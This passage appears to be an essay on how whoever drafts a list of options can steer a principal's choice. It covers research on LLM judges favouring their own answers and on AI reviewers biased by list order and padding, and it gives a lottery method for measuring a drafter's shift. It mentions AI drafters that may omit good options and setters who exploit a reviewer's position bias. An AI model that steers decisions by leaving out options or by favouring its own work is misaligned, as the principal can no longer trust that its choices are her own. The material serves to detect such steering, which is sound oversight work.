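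Using several models helps more with adding options to a list than with choosing among them by vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A principal who sees every model's suggestions therefore has a better chance of seeing the right option than one who sees only the majority's choice. The 98.4% makes pooling look easier than it is, because each question had only a few possible answers and 15 models had many chances to pick the right one. A pooled list of real policies could be very long, and somebody would still have to choose from it.

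### An AI as the reviewer

A reviewer who can only strike options off a list has a veto but no proposal power. Such a reviewer may catch a battle plan that uses the wrong sensor, but can't add a budget of 50 that the superintendent left out. The decision-maker should therefore ask the reviewer what is missing as well as what is wrong.

She should also avoid having the drafting model review its own work, because it may favor that work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in medicine. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it, and all eight models favored their own answers. Revealing the names reduced the gap by only about 0.1 of a place.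 In simulated conversations with patients, the gap was about half as large.

Other results are more mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favored their own work, nine marked it down, and three did neither. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model competing with a much weaker one may be right to prefer its own answers. This objection hardly applies to Ansari and colleagues, who compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Self-preference isn't universal, but using a different model as the reviewer is an easy precaution.

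The reviewer also needs good judgment. When Anthropic tested its model Fable 5 on pairs of research proposals, the model agreed with human preferences 60% of the time. Random guessing would get 50%, and Anthropic estimates that its researchers would get 77%. Evans similarly found that AI evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) asked models to find the one right answer among 5 to 160 options. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, and the models increasingly favored options near the top. When the right answer came near the end, they often stuck with an early favorite. Filling the prompt with irrelevant text didn't produce the same decline, so the difficulty seems to come from comparing many options, not just from reading a lot of text. Most of the models were small, but a strong commercial one also became less accurate.

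A superintendent who knows that an AI will screen his list could therefore put 75 at the top and 50 near the bottom. The principal can counter this by shuffling the list several times and combining the answers, or by splitting it into small groups and then comparing the winners. Each method raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on lists of 160, but required more computing.

Padding a list with irrelevant options can also affect an AI reviewer. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) made almost 300,000 requests to Jev, a commercial model that gives each option on a list a probability of being right. Adding an option from an unrelated subject, which Jev gave almost no chance, typically changed the odds between the right answer and its main rival by a factor of about 1.2. With 255 options on the list, the factor reached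 about 2.8.

Adding an option similar to the wrong answer took support away from it, whereas the decoy effect in people would have made the wrong answer more attractive. A setter might try to exploit this by surrounding an option he dislikes with near-copies, but near-copies of the right answer did it no detectable harm when they came last. When Jev answered a separate yes-or-no question about each option, padding barely affected the scores, but Jev then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. A principal who fears a padded list has to decide whether that protection is worth the lost accuracy.

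### How to measure the shift

Finding out how much a setter changes decisions requires some idea of what would have happened without him. An organization that makes many similar decisions can get this with a lottery:

1. The principal writes down her ideal before she sees any options.
2. The setter submits his list, along with a record of every option he dropped and why.
3. A lottery selects some of the decisions. For these, a second team that hasn't seen his list drafts one of the same length.
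4. The principal chooses from the second team's list in the selected decisions and from the setter's list in the others.
5. An analyst compares the average outcomes.

The lottery has to come after the setter submits his list, or he could behave well only when he knows someone is checking. The lists should be equally long because longer lists can lead people to choose more extreme options.

An easier method is to let the principal choose from the setter's list, then show her a longer list that adds the options the setter dropped and the second team's options, and let her choose again. This gives a result for each decision, but it may understate the setter's power because people tend to stick to a choice they have just made.

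Either way, a simple score shows how far the outcome has moved from the principal's ideal, p, toward the setter's, a. If she chooses x from his list and w from the wider list, then

total shift = (x − p) / (a − p)

shift due to the list = (x − w) / (a − p).

In the original example, a budget of 80 gives a total shift of 30/40, or 75%. In the made-up decisions below, the mayor's ideal is always 50 and the department heads always want 90.

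| Decision | Choice from the head's list | Choice from the wider list | Total shift | Shift due to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | 75 | 50 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Roads | 70 | 65 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Libraries | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| Parks | 45 | 50 | −12.5% | −12.5% |
| Average | 60 | 53.75 | 25% | 15.6% |

The roads budget ended up halfway to the department head's ideal, but he didn't cause most of that shift, because even the wider list had no option below 65 that the mayor liked better. The parks list served the mayor badly without helping the department head, which looks more like poor drafting than an attempt to get more money.

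The record of dropped options helps to explain the scores. Someone can check a reason like "we couldn't find a contractor", but "the mayor wouldn't like it" means that the drafter has made her decision for her. Outside experts can also rank the dropped options alongside the others, as Ansari and colleagues had outside judges rank each model's answers. If the experts rank a budget of 50 second on average and the department head ranks it sixth, the gap is four places. He may know something they don't, so one gap proves little. Gaps that nearly always count against cheap options are stronger evidence of steering.

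A record can't include options the setter never thought of, so it doesn't replace the second team. Keeping a record takes a human drafter a few minutes per option. An AI can record everything automatically, but the result may be too long to read in full, so a reviewer would have to check a random sample.

The second team is the main expense. Suppose the outcomes of similar decisions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the setter's lists shift them by 10 on average. For an 80% chance of detecting that shift at the usual 5% significance level, the organization needs about 63 decisions with each kind of list. If the lottery selects one decision in five, the organization needs about 200 decisions in total but only 40 extra lists. A company that draws up hundreds of hiring shortlists could manage this, but a president deciding once how many troops to send to a war would have to rely on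 the wider list and the record of dropped options.

### What can mislead the score

The calculation depends on knowing the principal's ideal. If the mayor really wanted 65 for schools when she wrote down 50, her choice of 75 is a total shift of 10/25, or 40%, not 62.5%. On an unfamiliar matter, she may have no settled ideal. Even then, the gap between 75 and 50 is informative because it compares two choices she made.

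Her ideal can also change for good reasons. If the superintendent shows her that a school roof is about to collapse, her ideal may rise from 50 to 60, and those 10 points shouldn't be counted as agenda power. But if he talks her into wanting 75 by exaggerating the danger, a score based on her new ideal is zero even though he got what he wanted. She should therefore write down her ideal again after hearing his case, along with the claims that changed her mind, so that someone else can check whether they were true.

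With an AI drafter, the setter's ideal may be harder to find than the principal's, because the model may have no stable goal. An analyst can leave the setter's ideal out of the calculation and report the shift in points, or in dollars, from one list to the other. If the shift averages zero over many decisions, the model may still be leaving out good options, sometimes benefiting one side and sometimes the other. The analyst could detect this by measuring the average distance from the principal's ideal.

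The score understates the setter's power most when the second list comes from a drafter with the same blind spots. If two copies of one model both leave out 50, the mayor picks 75 from both lists, and the measured shift due to the list is zero. At least some of the second lists should therefore come from people who haven't consulted the model, even though their lists take the longest and cost the most to produce.
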